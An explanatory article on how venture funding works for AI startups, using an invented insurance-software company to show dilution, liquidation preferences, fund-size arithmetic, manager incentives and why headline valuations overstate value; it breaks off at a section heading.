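# Raising Money versus Making Money in Venture-Funded AI Companies

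## How venture funding works and when it conflicts with profit

Venture capital is money that investors put into young private companies in return for shares. The company pays no interest and usually has no deadline to repay the money. The investors profit if they later sell their shares for more than they paid. This funding suits companies that have to spend for years before they sell much. Many companies that build products on artificial intelligence (AI) are in that position because training and running AI models takes a lot of expensive computing power.

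A venture-funded company can get cash by earning it from customers or by selling more shares. The same work often helps with both, because investors like to see paying customers. The two conflict when work that helps the company sell shares makes it less likely to earn a profit.

### One company from first round to exit

Marlow is an invented company, and its round numbers are invented too. It sells software that uses an AI model to read insurance claims. Its two founders hold 8 million shares and have set aside another 2 million for employees.

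Marlow's first outside money comes from a venture capital fund, which pools other people's money to buy shares in young companies. The fund's backers might be pension schemes, university endowments or rich families. Some funds are partnerships between a general partner and investors who join as limited partners, according to *What do I need to know before starting a private fund?* by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. The general partner manages the fund and picks the companies. A fund typically lasts ten years, according to Carta's *Venture capital regulations*, so the manager has roughly that long to buy shares and find buyers for them.

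The fund pays $2.5 million for 2.5 million new Marlow shares, at $1 each. This sale is a funding round. The headline valuation is the new share price multiplied by all 12.5 million shares, or $12.5 million, although the fund paid only $2.5 million. The founders still hold 8 million shares, but their stake has fallen from 80% to 64%, which investors call dilution.

The fund receives preferred shares, while the founders and employees hold common (ordinary) shares. When someone buys the company, common shareholders usually get their money last, after lenders and preferred shareholders have been paid in full, according to the SEC's glossary of fundraising terms (2024).

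Over the next year customers pay Marlow $1 million, which is its revenue. Serving those customers costs $600,000, mostly for running the AI model. Marlow therefore keeps 40 cents of each dollar, a gross margin of 40%. Salaries, rent and selling cost another $2.4 million, so the company loses $2 million. If cash comes in and goes out when the accounts record it, $2 million is also Marlow's yearly burn, and the $2.5 million from the first round gives it a runway of 15 months. It is useful to ask how a founder calculated burn, because someone who counts only the money going out, and ignores what customers pay in, will put Marlow's figure at $3 million.

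With three months of cash left, Marlow sells another 2.5 million shares, this time at $4 each.

| Marlow (invented figures) | At the start | After the first round | After the second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total shares | 10 million | 12.5 million | 15 million |
| Price of a new share | – | $1 | $4 |
| Headline valuation | – | $12.5 million | $60 million |
| Founders own | 80% | 64% | 53% |
| Employees own | 20% | 16% | 13% |
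| First fund owns | – | 20% | 17% |
| Second-round investors own | – | – | 17% |
| First fund's stake, as recorded | – | $2.5 million | $10 million |

The rise in the bottom row is a markup. The first fund paid $2.5 million for shares that it now records at $10 million, but it has not yet received any money from them.

Shareholders get cash at an exit, when a buyer takes over the company or the company lists its shares on a stock market. Suppose Marlow raises no more money and a larger software firm buys it five years later for $150 million, or $10 a share. The first fund gets $25 million, ten times what it put in, and the founders get $80 million. If the buyer instead pays only $30 million, an equal split would come to $2 a share, half of what the second-round investors paid. They therefore use their liquidation preference, the right to take their $10 million back first. The other 12.5 million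 shares divide the remaining $20 million, so the first fund gets $4 million for a stake it had recorded at $10 million.

Actual gaps between valuation and sale price can be wider. *The cracks in venture are beginning to show* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that Airtable, a software company, sold for $1.28 billion in cash in 2026, after its valuation peaked at $11.7 billion in 2021. Airtable is an extreme case, but most exits by the most highly valued companies have lately fallen short too. *Most Unicorn Exit Valuations Were Below Latest Private Financing Valuations* (EconoTimes, 2026) covers 15 exits in the third quarter of 2026 by unicorns, which are private companies valued at $1 billion or more. Ten were below the valuation from the company's last private round.

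### A loss, a large risk and a misalignment

People who criticize venture-funded companies often run together three things that call for different responses.

A loss can be a sound investment. Suppose Marlow spends $1,200 on advertising and sales staff to win one small customer, who then pays $100 a month, leaving $60 after the cost of running the model. If Marlow wins 1,000 such customers in a year, spread evenly over the months, it spends $1.2 million and gets back about $360,000, for a loss of about $840,000. But each customer repays the cost of winning them after 20 months, and one who stays for five years brings in $3,600. Faster growth therefore increases this year's loss but also later earnings, provided that Marlow keeps its $60 margin and customers stay. If they leave after a year, Marlow loses $480 on each one.

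A company can take a large risk and still be pursuing profit. Suppose it spends $20 million training a specialized model that has a one-in-ten chance of earning $500 million and will otherwise earn nothing. The project will probably fail, but its expected return is $50 million, so a company that turned it down for something safe and small would be giving up expected profit. Venture funds exist to make bets like this. Kyle Stanford, who directs US venture research at PitchBook, a company that collects data on private deals, reports in *AI, Megadeals, and the Making of a Concentrated Venture Market* (2025) that around 80% of venture investments return no more than the original stake and fewer than 5% return at least twenty times the stake. The failure of a funded company is therefore weak evidence that anyone's incentives were wrong.

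Misalignment with profitability occurs when the choice that best helps a company raise money lowers its expected lifetime profit. Suppose a software company called Marlow has $3 million to spend before it next needs investors. It could make its software cheaper to run, which would add $8 million to its expected lifetime profit but hardly change this year's revenue. Or it could sell to new customers below cost. Revenue would triple, but most of those customers would leave as soon as the price went up, and Marlow's expected lifetime profit would fall by $4 million. If the next investors look mainly at growth, Marlow will get a higher price for its shares by selling below cost.

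The calculation has to include what the company does with the money it raises. Perhaps the below-cost sales bring in a round that Marlow could not have closed otherwise, and the round pays for a product that earns $20 million more than it costs. Selling below cost then earns $16 million in total, compared with $8 million for the alternative, and there was no misalignment. This is the best defence a founder has for subsidizing customers, and sometimes it is correct. It depends on the product that the new money will pay for, so a founder who can describe the growth in detail but the product only vaguely has not really made the case.

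Existing shareholders can also gain from a choice that harms the company. If new investors overpay because growth looked better than it was, the existing shareholders give up a smaller part of the company for the same cash. This gain comes at the new investors' expense and adds nothing to profit.

A company that makes money can still disappoint its venture investors. Rick Zullo, who runs the early-stage fund Equal Ventures, said in an interview for the second-quarter *Venture Monitor* market report (PitchBook-NVCA, 2026) that many strong companies that grow and produce cash, but are out of fashion, "end up looking like zombies in venture portfolios". He wants companies to have a path to profit in case investors lose interest in their field, and warns against letting them become "addicted to venture funding". This is one investor's impression, and his firm is small enough that a billion-dollar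 exit would transform it.

### Who gains when a round closes

When Marlow's second round closed, the founders got $10 million to spend on their plans and perhaps another few years in charge. They also got a paper fortune of 8 million shares at $4 each. The employees kept their jobs and saw the paper value of their shares rise. Neither the founders nor the employees could spend this paper wealth unless they found a buyer for their shares, and most people in their position can't find one. Sales of existing shares in private companies reached an estimated $106.3 billion in 2025, but 20 companies accounted for 86.4% of the trading, according to the yearbook of the National Venture Capital Association, the US industry's trade body (NVCA, 2026).

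The first fund's markup is useful to its manager well before any exit. Managers commonly charge their backers 2% of the fund or slightly more each year, and take 20% to 25% of the profits once the fund has sold its shares. On a hypothetical $100 million fund, the yearly fee is about $2 million, however Marlow performs. To keep earning fees, the manager has to raise another fund, and a portfolio full of markups helps with that, though how much it helps in 2026 is less clear. Zullo told PitchBook-NVCA that managers without "heat" find it very hard to raise money even with solid returns on paper and some cash already paid out, which suggests that backers have become warier of markups.

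Backers of venture funds gain only when the funds return cash, and from 2022 to 2024 they received $322 billion less than they put in, by NVCA's count. The first-quarter *Venture Monitor* (PitchBook-NVCA, 2026) reports that the median fund started in the past decade has paid out less than its backers paid in. This is partly because some of these funds are young, since a fund started in 2022 would hardly have repaid anyone by 2026 even in a good market. But nearly 45% of unicorns raised their first venture round in 2016 or earlier, so their first investors and employees have held shares for about ten years or more.

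Even people who have to wait for an exit can make money without the company turning a profit, as long as a buyer expects one or wants the company for some other reason. In the first half of 2026, SpaceX announced that it would pay $60 billion for Cursor, a four-year-old coding startup. The shareholders who own the business after the exit are the ones who depend on its profit.

### The market in 2026, and why a few rounds dominate it

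US venture investment came to $515.8 billion in the first three quarters of 2026, about 44% more than in all of 2021, the previous record year. NVCA (2026), summarizing the third-quarter *Venture Monitor*, put AI companies' share at 82.7%, or roughly $427 billion. Exits have not kept up. Only 18 companies went public in the third quarter, while 992 unicorns were valued at a combined $5.7 trillion. SpaceX completed the largest listing in history earlier in the year, but Emily Zheng, an analyst at PitchBook, told Garfinkle in November that the market for new listings remained closed to all but a very select group, such as SpaceX and the AI developer Anthropic.

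A handful of deals make up most of the investment total. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, raised $122 billion in the first quarter, and Anthropic raised $65 billion in the second. Those two rounds make up about a third of the nine-month figure. Without its five largest deals, the first-quarter total would fall from $267.2 billion to about $72 billion.

Computing costs explain much of this. OpenAI and Anthropic train very large general-purpose models, and Stanford says venture money helps such companies cover the rising cost of training. In the second-quarter PitchBook-NVCA report, Ginger Chambless of J.P. Morgan compares investment at this end of the market to infrastructure finance, with very large cheques and long waits.

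The largest AI deals are too big for an ordinary venture fund to finance. NVCA estimates that other investors, such as hedge funds, sovereign wealth funds and large corporations, supplied between a quarter and a third of the money that went into venture-backed companies in 2025. In some deals, a cloud computing company invests billions in an AI developer, the developer spends much of the money on that company's data centres, and the cloud company books the spending as revenue. Industry estimates cited by NVCA suggest that up to 30% of AI deal value involves some version of this arrangement. The cloud company can gain from such a deal even if its shares in the developer never pay off, so the incentives of a ten-year fund are a poor guide to the very largest deals.

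Investors also crowd into companies that already look like winners, because venture returns are lopsided. If a few companies will produce nearly all the gains, missing one costs a fund more than backing several failures. The favored companies can then put off going public, because private investors will supply sums that once required a stock market. Companies that listed in 2025 did so a median of 7.85 years after their first venture round, the longest median wait on NVCA's record.

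A company like Marlow raises money in a much smaller market. Rounds under $100 million drew $51.4 billion in the first half of 2026, according to PitchBook-NVCA, about the same pace as in 2025, while total investment ran at more than twice the 2025 rate. AI also accounts for a smaller share of deals, about 43%, than of dollars invested. More companies are competing for the money in these smaller rounds. An estimated 5,674 raised their first venture round in those six months, which puts 2026 on course for a record.

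## Work out how large an outcome the investors need

A founder can use a fund's size, the multiple it aims for and the share of each company it expects to own at exit to estimate how big an exit the investor needs. For example, a hypothetical $500 million fund that aims to return three times its money needs $1.5 billion. If it owns 15% of each company at exit, those exits must total $10 billion.

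If this fund owns 15% of Marlow, the invented insurance-software company, and Marlow sells for $150 million, the fund gets $22.5 million, which is 4.5% of the money it raised. The fund would need 67 sales of that size to reach its target.

| Fund size (invented, 15% ownership) | Total exits needed to triple the fund | Share of the fund that a $150 million sale returns |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $1 billion | 45% |
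| $500 million | $10 billion | 4.5% |
| $5 billion | $100 billion | 0.45% |

Fees make the target harder to reach. A manager who charges 2% a year for ten years takes $100 million out of the $500 million, so the remaining $400 million has to return 3.75 times its cost. For the backers to triple their money after the manager also takes 20% of the profit, exits have to total nearly $11.7 billion.

A fund that owns more of each company can manage with smaller exits. In *How to Align Founder and VC Incentives*, Tunguz (2013) describes a hypothetical $500 million fund that owns 25% of each company, which cuts the total exit value it needs to $6 billion. If 15 of its 50 companies succeed, they need to be worth $400 million each on average. A $50 million fund with 10% stakes and ten successes needs an average of only $150 million, and a sale of that size would add little to the large fund's returns.

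Investors can lose interest in a profitable company that is too small for them. *Risk-Seeking Governance* (Broughman and Wansley, 2023) describes Trados, a translation-software company whose shareholders later fought over its sale in court. In late 2004, Trados made a record quarterly profit of $1.1 million, and its chief executive asked for $4 million to expand into a neighbouring market. The investors on the board showed little interest, and one of them, from the venture firm Sequoia, told his partners that he was "not spending a lot of time on this investment". The company was likely to sell for about $60 million, of which the investors would receive $57.9 million through their liquidation preferences. These investors wanted to sell rather than gamble, so a fund's need for a huge exit can also lead it to give up on a company early.

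### Most new money is in large funds

US venture funds raised $108.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Funds of $500 million or more raised 78.1% of that, according to NVCA, although they made up only 6% of the funds that closed. In the first quarter, five firms raised 73.1% of the total. Large funds also held 58.7% of the money that managers had raised but not yet invested, up from 39.9% a decade earlier, according to a late 2025 PitchBook analyst note by Kyle Stanford.

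NVCA's yearbook partly attributes this concentration to the shortage of exits. Backers who have received little cash from old funds have less to put into new ones, and they favour a few well-known firms that can get into expensive AI companies. Most of the available money therefore comes from funds to which a $150 million sale would make little difference. But the other 94% of funds still raised about $24 billion, and a founder who needs $3 million can approach them.

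Investors disagree about whether the largest funds can find enough big exits. Founder Collective's *$1B Funds Require Outcomes That Are Rarer Than You Think* covers roughly 100,000 venture-backed companies founded since 2000. About 450 of them reached an exit worth more than $1 billion, fewer than 100 passed $10 billion and about a dozen passed $100 billion. A $1 billion fund that owns 10% of a company needs a $10 billion exit to get its money back from that company alone, and a $10 billion fund with the same stake needs a $100 billion exit.

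Torenberg (2026), in *The Case for Scaling Venture*, replies that exits are getting larger and more common. By his count, about 150 companies a year now reach $100 million in revenue, up from about 15. He also says some firms have returned more than ten times a $1 billion fund, but he doesn't name the funds. Torenberg works for Andreessen Horowitz, which runs very large funds, while Founder Collective runs small ones, so each side is defending its own business.

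Founder Collective's count probably understates the odds for a company starting now, because many companies in the pool are young and hundreds of unicorns have not yet exited. But even if the odds were several times better, a $10 billion fund would still depend on very few companies.

Another way to test a fund's ambitions is the "venture arrogance score" of Josh Kopelman, a co-founder of First Round Capital. *Interview with Josh Kopelman (First Round Capital)* (Torstensson, 2025) explains the score as the share of all startup value that a multi-billion-dollar fund would have to capture to return four times its money. A $5 billion fund would have to collect $20 billion from its own stakes.

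### A few investments produce most of the returns

A fund usually can't reach its target through many moderate successes, because most of its investments will return little. About 6% of investments produced about 60% of the returns in records that one large backer of venture funds gave to Chris Dixon of Andreessen Horowitz. The best investment returned about 20 times its cost in a successful fund, and about 70 times in the most successful funds. Those top funds also had more losing investments than the others, according to Broughman and Wansley's account of the data.

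The venture firm Correlation Ventures found a similar pattern in a larger sample of about 21,000 financings. Roughly 65% failed to return the money invested, and fewer than 4% returned ten times or more, according to The VC Corner's *Everything You Knew About VC Fund Math Is Wrong*.

If a fund makes 20 equal investments, one that returns 60 times its cost triples the fund even if the other 19 fail. A company that is sure to double its investors' money returns only a tenth of the fund's original value. A manager will therefore reasonably ask whether every company could become enormous.

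### Three plans for Marlow

Suppose Marlow can follow one of three plans. All three cost the same, and the company is worth nothing if its plan fails. The steady plan is to sell to insurers that already want the product. The other two are gambles that aim at the whole insurance industry and differ only in their chance of success. One of Marlow's founders will own 20% at exit.

| Marlow's plans (invented figures) | Steady plan | Good gamble | Bad gamble |
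|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 60% | 4% | 1.5% |
| Value if it succeeds | $150 million | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Expected value of the company | $90 million | $200 million | $75 million |
| Expected value of the fund's 15% | $13.5 million | $30 million | $11.25 million |
| Expected value of the founder's 20% | $18 million | $40 million | $15 million |

The good gamble will fail 24 times out of 25, but its expected value is more than twice that of the steady plan. An investor who urges Marlow to take it is not asking it to give up expected profit, if the company's price reflects the profit its owners can expect. The bad gamble offers the same prize but lowers the company's expected value by $15 million.

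The two gambles would look almost identical to the board. Aiming for a $5 billion outcome beats the steady plan only if the chance of reaching it is above 1.8%, and nobody can measure the chance of a unique event that precisely. Founder Collective's figures give a starting point. Only 0.45% of the companies in its pool have had an exit above $1 billion, so a founder who claims a 4% chance of $5 billion is claiming far better odds than average. The 60% chance in the steady plan is generous too, given how many investments fail. A founder who uses either figure should be able to say what makes Marlow different.

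A founder may prefer the steady plan even to the good gamble, because the fund can spread its money over 30 companies and the founder has only one. Broughman and Wansley model this difference by assuming that the benefit of money grows with its square root, so four times as much money makes someone only twice as well off. For a founder with no other wealth, a 60% chance of $30 million is worth as much as a certain $10.8 million. A 4% chance of $1 billion is worth only $1.6 million, and the bad gamble is worth about $225,000.

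The exact formula is a modelling choice, and a founder who is already rich would care less about the risk. But the worry is realistic. Broughman and Wansley cite 2010 research by Robert Hall and Susan Woodward, who found that about three-quarters of founders of venture-backed companies got nothing at exit.

### Why an investor might back the bad gamble

An investor who cared only about the expected value of a 15% stake would rank the bad gamble last, but a fund manager's pay can reverse that ranking. The manager receives 20% of the fund's profits, known as carried interest or carry, but owes nothing if the fund loses money. Broughman and Wansley compare carry to a stock option, which becomes more valuable as the range of possible results widens.

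The invented $500 million fund now holds 15% stakes in 30 companies that all follow the same plan and succeed or fail independently. The manager's carry is 20% of whatever the fund returns above $500 million. With the steady plan, the fund can expect to return $405 million, and only $675 million even if all 30 companies succeed. With the bad gamble, it can expect about $338 million, so its backers do worse on average, but a single success would return $750 million and put the fund in profit. The manager's expected carry is about $31 million with the bad gamble and less than $300,000 with the steady plan.

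A manager who could tell the gambles apart would still choose the good one, which has an expected carry of about $109 million. The bad gamble's appeal also depends on the fund's performance. Once a fund is safely in profit, each extra dollar earns the manager 20 cents, so the plan with the higher expected value is also better for the manager. If the fund is far from making a profit, Marlow's $22.5 million from a modest sale adds nothing to carry, and only a very large exit can produce any.

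Shareholders of Good Technology, whose sale also led to a lawsuit, claimed that investors on its board had refused a stock-market listing because it would not have returned enough for them to earn carry. The board held out for a more lucrative exit, which never came. Broughman and Wansley use the case to show how carry can encourage excessive risk, although a claim in a lawsuit is weak evidence of the directors' motives.

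Fees give managers a reason to raise larger funds even if returns suffer. At 2% a year for ten years, a $500 million fund that triples pays its manager $100 million in fees and $200 million in carry. A $1 billion fund that only doubles pays $200 million in fees and the same $200 million in carry. The manager earns $100 million more from the larger fund, while its backers get 1.8 times their money instead of 2.6 times. Torenberg defends large funds by arguing that the fees pay for help with hiring, sales and government relations, which makes their companies more likely to win. If so, a large fund might improve Marlow's chances, but Marlow would also need a much larger exit to matter to that fund.

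The manager has to raise the next fund before most of the companies in the current one have exited, so a markup can make the bad gamble attractive. Suppose the gamble would triple Marlow's revenue within two years and lead to a new round at four times the old share price, while the steady plan would need no new round and so produce no markup. If the markup helped the manager raise another $500 million fund, the manager would collect $10 million a year in fees from it, starting long before anyone learned whether Marlow was worth $5 billion or nothing.

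An early investor may be able to turn the markup into cash by selling to a more optimistic buyer. The venture firm Benchmark made hundreds of millions of dollars on the office-rental company WeWork, according to Broughman and Wansley, although WeWork had to abandon its first attempt to list on the stock market.

*Managing Performance Signals Through Delay* (2018) found that venture managers handled their companies differently while they were raising a new fund. They put off revealing bad news until the fund had closed, after which write-offs doubled and the managers put more money into relatively weak companies. Both newer managers and those with long track records did this, and it cost their backers money. The finding supports the claim that recorded values matter in fundraising, but it concerns the timing of bad news and does not establish that managers choose worse plans for their companies.

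### Young investors who hurry companies to an exit

Older research looks at exits instead of markups. *Grandstanding in the venture capital industry* (Gompers, 1996) tested whether young venture firms "grandstand", meaning they take companies public early to build a reputation and raise their next fund. The study used 433 stock-market listings from 1978 to 1987 to compare companies whose lead venture firm was less than six years old with those that had an older backer.

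Companies backed by young venture firms were younger when they listed. These firms had spent less time on the companies' boards and held smaller stakes, and they tended to time the listing just before or during their own fundraising. Their companies' shares were also more underpriced, which means new investors paid less for them than they fetched once trading began. Founders and other existing shareholders lose from underpricing because they give up part of the company too cheaply.

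Ben Amor and Kooli (2018), in *Grandstanding in the venture capital industry*, repeated the test on 609 listings and more than 800 acquisitions from 1995 to 2015. Venture firms under six years old took an average of 3.3 years to go from investment to listing, compared with 4.6 years for older firms. For acquisitions, the averages were 2.25 and 4.9 years. Part of this gap exists because a firm under six years old can't have held an investment for more than six years.

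The companies' ages are better evidence. When Ben Amor and Kooli moved the dividing line to ten years, companies with young backers went public at an average age of 5.6 years and the others at about 7.5. Average underpricing was 51% for the first group and 34% for the second. The medians were 22% and 15%, so a few extreme listings account for much of the difference in averages.

The later study did not reproduce the link with the next fund. With the six-year dividing line, young and old firms took about the same time to go from a listing to their next fund. With the ten-year line, older firms raised their next fund 14 months after a listing, and young firms took 19. An extra successful exit still attracted more new money for a young firm than for an established one, so young firms had something to gain by hurrying. But Ben Amor and Kooli left out exits for which they could not find the venture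 firm's next fund, so their results could be missing firms that rushed a company to market and still failed to raise money.

Other tests have given mixed results. Hibara and Mathew (2004), in *Grandstanding and Venture Capital Firms in Newly Established IPO Markets*, found that Japanese companies with young lead investors also went public at a younger age. Gill and Walz (2012), in *Going Public*, studied US listings from 1975 to 2010 and found that 79.9% of venture-backed companies left the stock exchange within ten years, compared with 37.2% of other companies. Grandstanding did not explain the pattern, because companies with experienced backers were more likely to leave. Gill and Walz think that a respected investor can persuade the market to accept a company that is barely ready. Their test covers what happened after the listing, so it does not rule out that young venture firms list companies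 too soon.

There is fairly good evidence that young venture firms exit earlier and accept worse prices. It is less certain that they do so to meet the timetable of their next fund. In either case, the research is about haste and provides little evidence on whether investors prefer bad gambles. The young firms with the most to prove also control little of the money in 2026. First-time funds raised about 4.5% of the total in the first nine months, and only 81 finished raising money, which put the year on course for the fewest in a decade.

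### What founders get in return for taking risks

Broughman and Wansley argue that when a founder prefers the steady plan and an investor wants a gamble, the investor wins the founder over with an unwritten bargain. The founder pursues very fast growth, and the investor offers early cash if the company does well, job security if it struggles and a soft landing if it fails, such as an acquisition that gives the founder a new job. The investor can't easily put these promises in a contract, so the founder has to rely on the investor's reputation for keeping them.

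In one worked example, a startup needs $20 million, which investors supply in two equal rounds. A low-risk strategy gives the company an expected value of $33 million, with possible results from $12 million to $75 million. A high-risk strategy raises the expected value to $50 million but carries a 50% chance of ending up worth nothing. The founder values money by the square-root formula and would choose the low-risk strategy if everyone held common shares.

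Preferred shares change the founder's choice. In the example, investors take back their $20 million first and then also receive a share of what is left. The low-risk strategy has four equally likely results, worth $12 million, $20 million, $25 million and $75 million. The founder now gets nothing from the first two and very little from the third, so she chooses the high-risk strategy. The common explanation for the liquidation preference is that it protects investors against a bad sale and attracts confident founders. Broughman and Wansley add that it makes a modest success less attractive to a founder.

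The founder still has to bear the risk, and early cash makes that easier. In the example, the investor buys $2 million of the founder's shares at a fair price if the company has made a good start. The founder's expected payout stays at $30 million, but the deal becomes worth about $2.5 million more to the founder, who keeps the $2 million even if the company later collapses.

The high-risk strategy in this example has the higher expected value, as the good gamble does for Marlow. The theory therefore explains how an investor might persuade a cautious founder to do something that is good for the company. But early cash can also persuade a founder to accept a plan that is bad for the company. By the same formula, if Marlow's founder sold $5 million of shares early, at a price based on the good gamble's expected value, the founder would slightly prefer that gamble to the steady plan. If the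 founder instead sold a little over $9 million of shares early, at a price based on the bad gamble's lower expected value, the bad gamble would be as attractive as the steady plan. When a plan comes with early cash, the founder's agreement is therefore poor evidence that the plan is sound.

Broughman and Wansley also see reasons for investors to tolerate heavy losses. A company that has spent hundreds of millions has to become very large to earn the money back, so its founder is no longer tempted to settle for a modest profit. It also needs another funding round, which gives its investors more influence than they would have over a company that could cover its own costs. Losses would then be useful to an investor for reasons other than the growth they buy, which comes close to misalignment with profitability. But Broughman and Wansley infer these motives from the incentives and have no direct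 measure of how often investors act on them.

### Investors as monitors

The older academic view, nearly the reverse, is that founders know more than their investors and might waste the money, exaggerate their prospects or take too much risk. Investors respond by paying out money in stages, taking board seats and replacing founders who perform badly. William Sahlman set out this view in 1990, and a good deal of evidence supports it. In an early survey, venture investors said they spent about half their time monitoring companies. Michael Ewens and Matt Marx later found that replacing founders improved companies' performance and made a good exit more likely.

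Investors seem to do less of this than they once did. Broughman and Wansley collect these figures from earlier research:

| Sign of investor control | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Boards that investors controlled after the first major venture round | 37.3% (2002) | 10.1% (2017) |
| Average stake sold in that round | 46% (2002) | 30% (2019) |
| Founders replaced as chief executive | 40% within 40 months (mid-1990s study) | About 15% within four years (first funded 2004–2014) |

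The decline is hard to reconcile with the idea that monitoring is investors' main contribution. It fits the unwritten bargain, but it also fits the simpler explanation that investors had more money to place and competed for founders by asking for less control. Cheaper cloud computing may have contributed by letting investors make many small investments and monitor each one less closely. Broughman and Wansley accept that these explanations may all be partly true, but they doubt that competition alone is enough, because investors could have offered higher prices instead of giving up control.

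There is little direct evidence that investors push founders into risk, because outsiders rarely see what happens in board meetings. One exception comes from Parker Conrad, chief executive of the insurance startup Zenefits, who recalled telling an investor on the board that the company planned to hire 20 salespeople by the end of 2014. The investor replied that the target should be five times higher. Zenefits later got into trouble for letting unlicensed staff sell insurance, but Conrad's recollection alone can't establish that the investor's pressure caused the violations.

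Early share sales by founders offer a better way to compare the two views. An investor who relied on monitoring should be wary of these sales, because a founder who has already cashed out has less reason to work hard. A partner at a Silicon Valley law firm estimated in 2021 that half of early venture rounds let founders sell some shares. That counts against the older view, though 2021 was also a record year in which founders had a lot of bargaining power. A stronger test would compare companies that raised money in the same year and check whether the founders who took bigger risks also got more cash. Broughman and Wansley did not run this test but call for more empirical work on why investors have moved away from monitoring.

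## Read the price and the terms of a round

Marlow's second round gave it a headline valuation of $60 million, calculated by applying the $4 price of the newest preferred shares to every share, although two-thirds of Marlow's shares were ordinary ones without a liquidation preference. Nobody had offered $60 million for the company. Investors call the $60 million a post-money valuation because it includes the $10 million of new cash. The pre-money valuation, without that cash, was $50 million.

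The protection attached to the newest shares can be worth a lot. In October 2014 the payments company Square sold 9.7 million preferred shares at $15.46 each, which gave it a headline valuation of $6 billion across 388 million total shares. Square promised the buyers at least $15.46 a share if the company was sold and at least $18.56 if it went public, ahead of all other shareholders. It went public 13 months later at $9 a share. To keep its promise, Square gave these investors extra shares worth $93 million, according to *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2017), while ordinary shareholders got none.

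### Who gets paid first in a sale

Suppose ordinary shareholders own 70% of a company, and two groups of investors own 15% each. Each group paid $100 million for its stake, which puts the headline valuation at about $667 million. Each group also has a liquidation preference for the amount it paid, so the preferences total $200 million.

When someone buys the company, each group can either take its $100 million back or convert its preferred shares into ordinary ones and take 15% of the price. In a $300 million sale, 15% is only $45 million, so both groups take their money back. Ordinary shareholders receive the remaining $100 million instead of the $210 million that their 70% share would be worth. In a $150 million sale, they receive nothing.

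| Sale price (invented figures) | Investors receive | Ordinary shareholders receive | 70% of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 million | $150 million | Nothing | $105 million |
| $300 million | $200 million | $100 million | $210 million |
| $500 million | $200 million | $300 million | $350 million |
| $1 billion | $300 million | $700 million | $700 million |

If the company sells for less than $200 million, the investors get every dollar. Between $200 million and about $667 million, every extra dollar goes to ordinary shareholders, so a founder has good reason to hold out for a better offer, while the investors gain nothing by waiting. Above about $667 million, the preferences stop mattering because the investors do better by converting to ordinary shares.

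These are the mildest terms in common use. If the newer investors had the right to twice their money, the preferences would total $300 million, and a $300 million sale would leave nothing for ordinary shareholders. Some investors negotiate "participation", which lets them take their money back and then share in what is left. If both groups had this right, ordinary shareholders would get $70 million from the $300 million sale. Seniority affects how investors divide the money among themselves. In the $150 million sale, the groups get $75 million each if they rank equally, but if the newer group ranks first, it gets $100 million and the older group gets $50 million.

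A stock-market listing usually forces preferred shares to convert into common shares, which ends their preferences. Investors who worry about a weak listing therefore ask for separate protection, as Square's did. Fortune (2017) reported that the meal-kit company Blue Apron gave Fidelity and other backers a right to extra shares in 2015 in exchange for a $2 billion valuation, and that they used it after a disappointing listing.

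### How much headlines overstate value

Gornall and Strebulaev tried to measure the gap between headline valuations and what companies are worth, using a sample of 135 US unicorns that had raised venture money between 2004 and early 2017. Lawyers and law students read each company's charter, the legal document that sets out what each class of shares receives. The average company had eight classes.

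Gornall and Strebulaev calculate a company's fair value from the price of its newest shares. They first write down what those shares would pay at every possible exit value. They then assume that the company's value moves randomly, with a yearly volatility of 90%, that the company exits after four years on average, and that a large company is more likely to list than a small one. The fair value is the company value today at which the newest shares are worth exactly what the investors paid.

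In the final version of Gornall and Strebulaev's study, headline valuations were 48% above fair value on average, with a median of 37% and a range of 5% to 187%. At the average, a company with a $1 billion headline valuation is worth about $676 million. Almost half the companies, 65 of 135, had a fair value below $1 billion. The newest share price overstated the value of ordinary shares by even more, 56%. Uber, whose newest investors had few special rights, had a headline valuation 12% above fair value. Square's was 171% above its fair value of $2.2 billion in 2014. A year later, the stock market valued Square at $2.66 billion, excluding the cash it raised in the listing.

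The 2017 version of the study shows how much each term matters. Its example is a company that raises $100 million at a $1 billion headline valuation and has one earlier group of investors. Each row below changes one term.

| What the newest investors get | Headline valuation exceeds fair value by |
|---|---|
| Their money back in a sale, ranking equally with earlier investors | 30% |
| The same, but ahead of earlier investors | 36% |
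| 1.25 times their money back in a sale | 42% |
| Their money back plus a share of the rest | 53% |
| Their money back in a listing as well as a sale | 56% |
| Twice their money back in a sale | 94% |

Even the plainest terms produce a 30% gap. Part of the gap arises because the headline valuation includes shares that the company has set aside for future employees but not yet issued. Without those shares, the gap is 23%. More than half of the companies in the study had given their newest investors at least one major protection beyond the plain terms.

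Some of the assumptions are open to dispute. When the researchers changed them one at a time, the median overstatement fell to 25% if companies had moderate debts, and to 23% if companies always chose the kind of exit that suited ordinary shareholders, an assumption Gornall and Strebulaev consider unrealistic. It rose to 48% if every exit above $1 billion was a listing and every smaller one a sale. The direction of the result is therefore much more reliable than the exact figure.

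A deeper objection is that the method assumes the newest investors paid the right price. It can be used to estimate how much of the headline valuation comes from protective terms, but not whether the investors were too optimistic about the business. The company is worth less than the calculated fair value if they overpaid, and more if they got a bargain. The protections also matter only when things go badly, since all the shares are worth the same in a very successful exit.

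Gornall and Strebulaev compared their estimates with 44 exits up to August 2017. Headline valuations were overstated by an average of 79% for the fifth of companies with the worst exits, and 43% for the fifth with the best. This is consistent with struggling companies offering generous terms to keep their headline valuations up, though 44 exits is a small sample. The best two-fifths of companies still exited above their last headline valuation on average.

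*Do Investors Overvalue Startups?* (Agarwal, Barber, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) later found a similar gap at mutual funds, which reported their older, less protected startup shares at 43% above fair value. But its method is related to Gornall and Strebulaev's, as Sialm (2024) points out in a discussion of the paper, so this is only partly independent confirmation. Both studies also predate most of the AI boom. It is hard to know whether AI companies now give investors more protection or less, because companies rarely publish their terms.

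An outsider can check whether a startup has disclosed the terms of its round. In the second-quarter PitchBook-NVCA report, Ginger Chambless of J.P. Morgan says that undisclosed terms remain unusually common among startups without a strong AI story or a leading market position. Undisclosed terms often accompany extra investor protection or a share price that is flat or down. An employee offered shares can ask how large the preferences are and who ranks first.

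### One round at two prices

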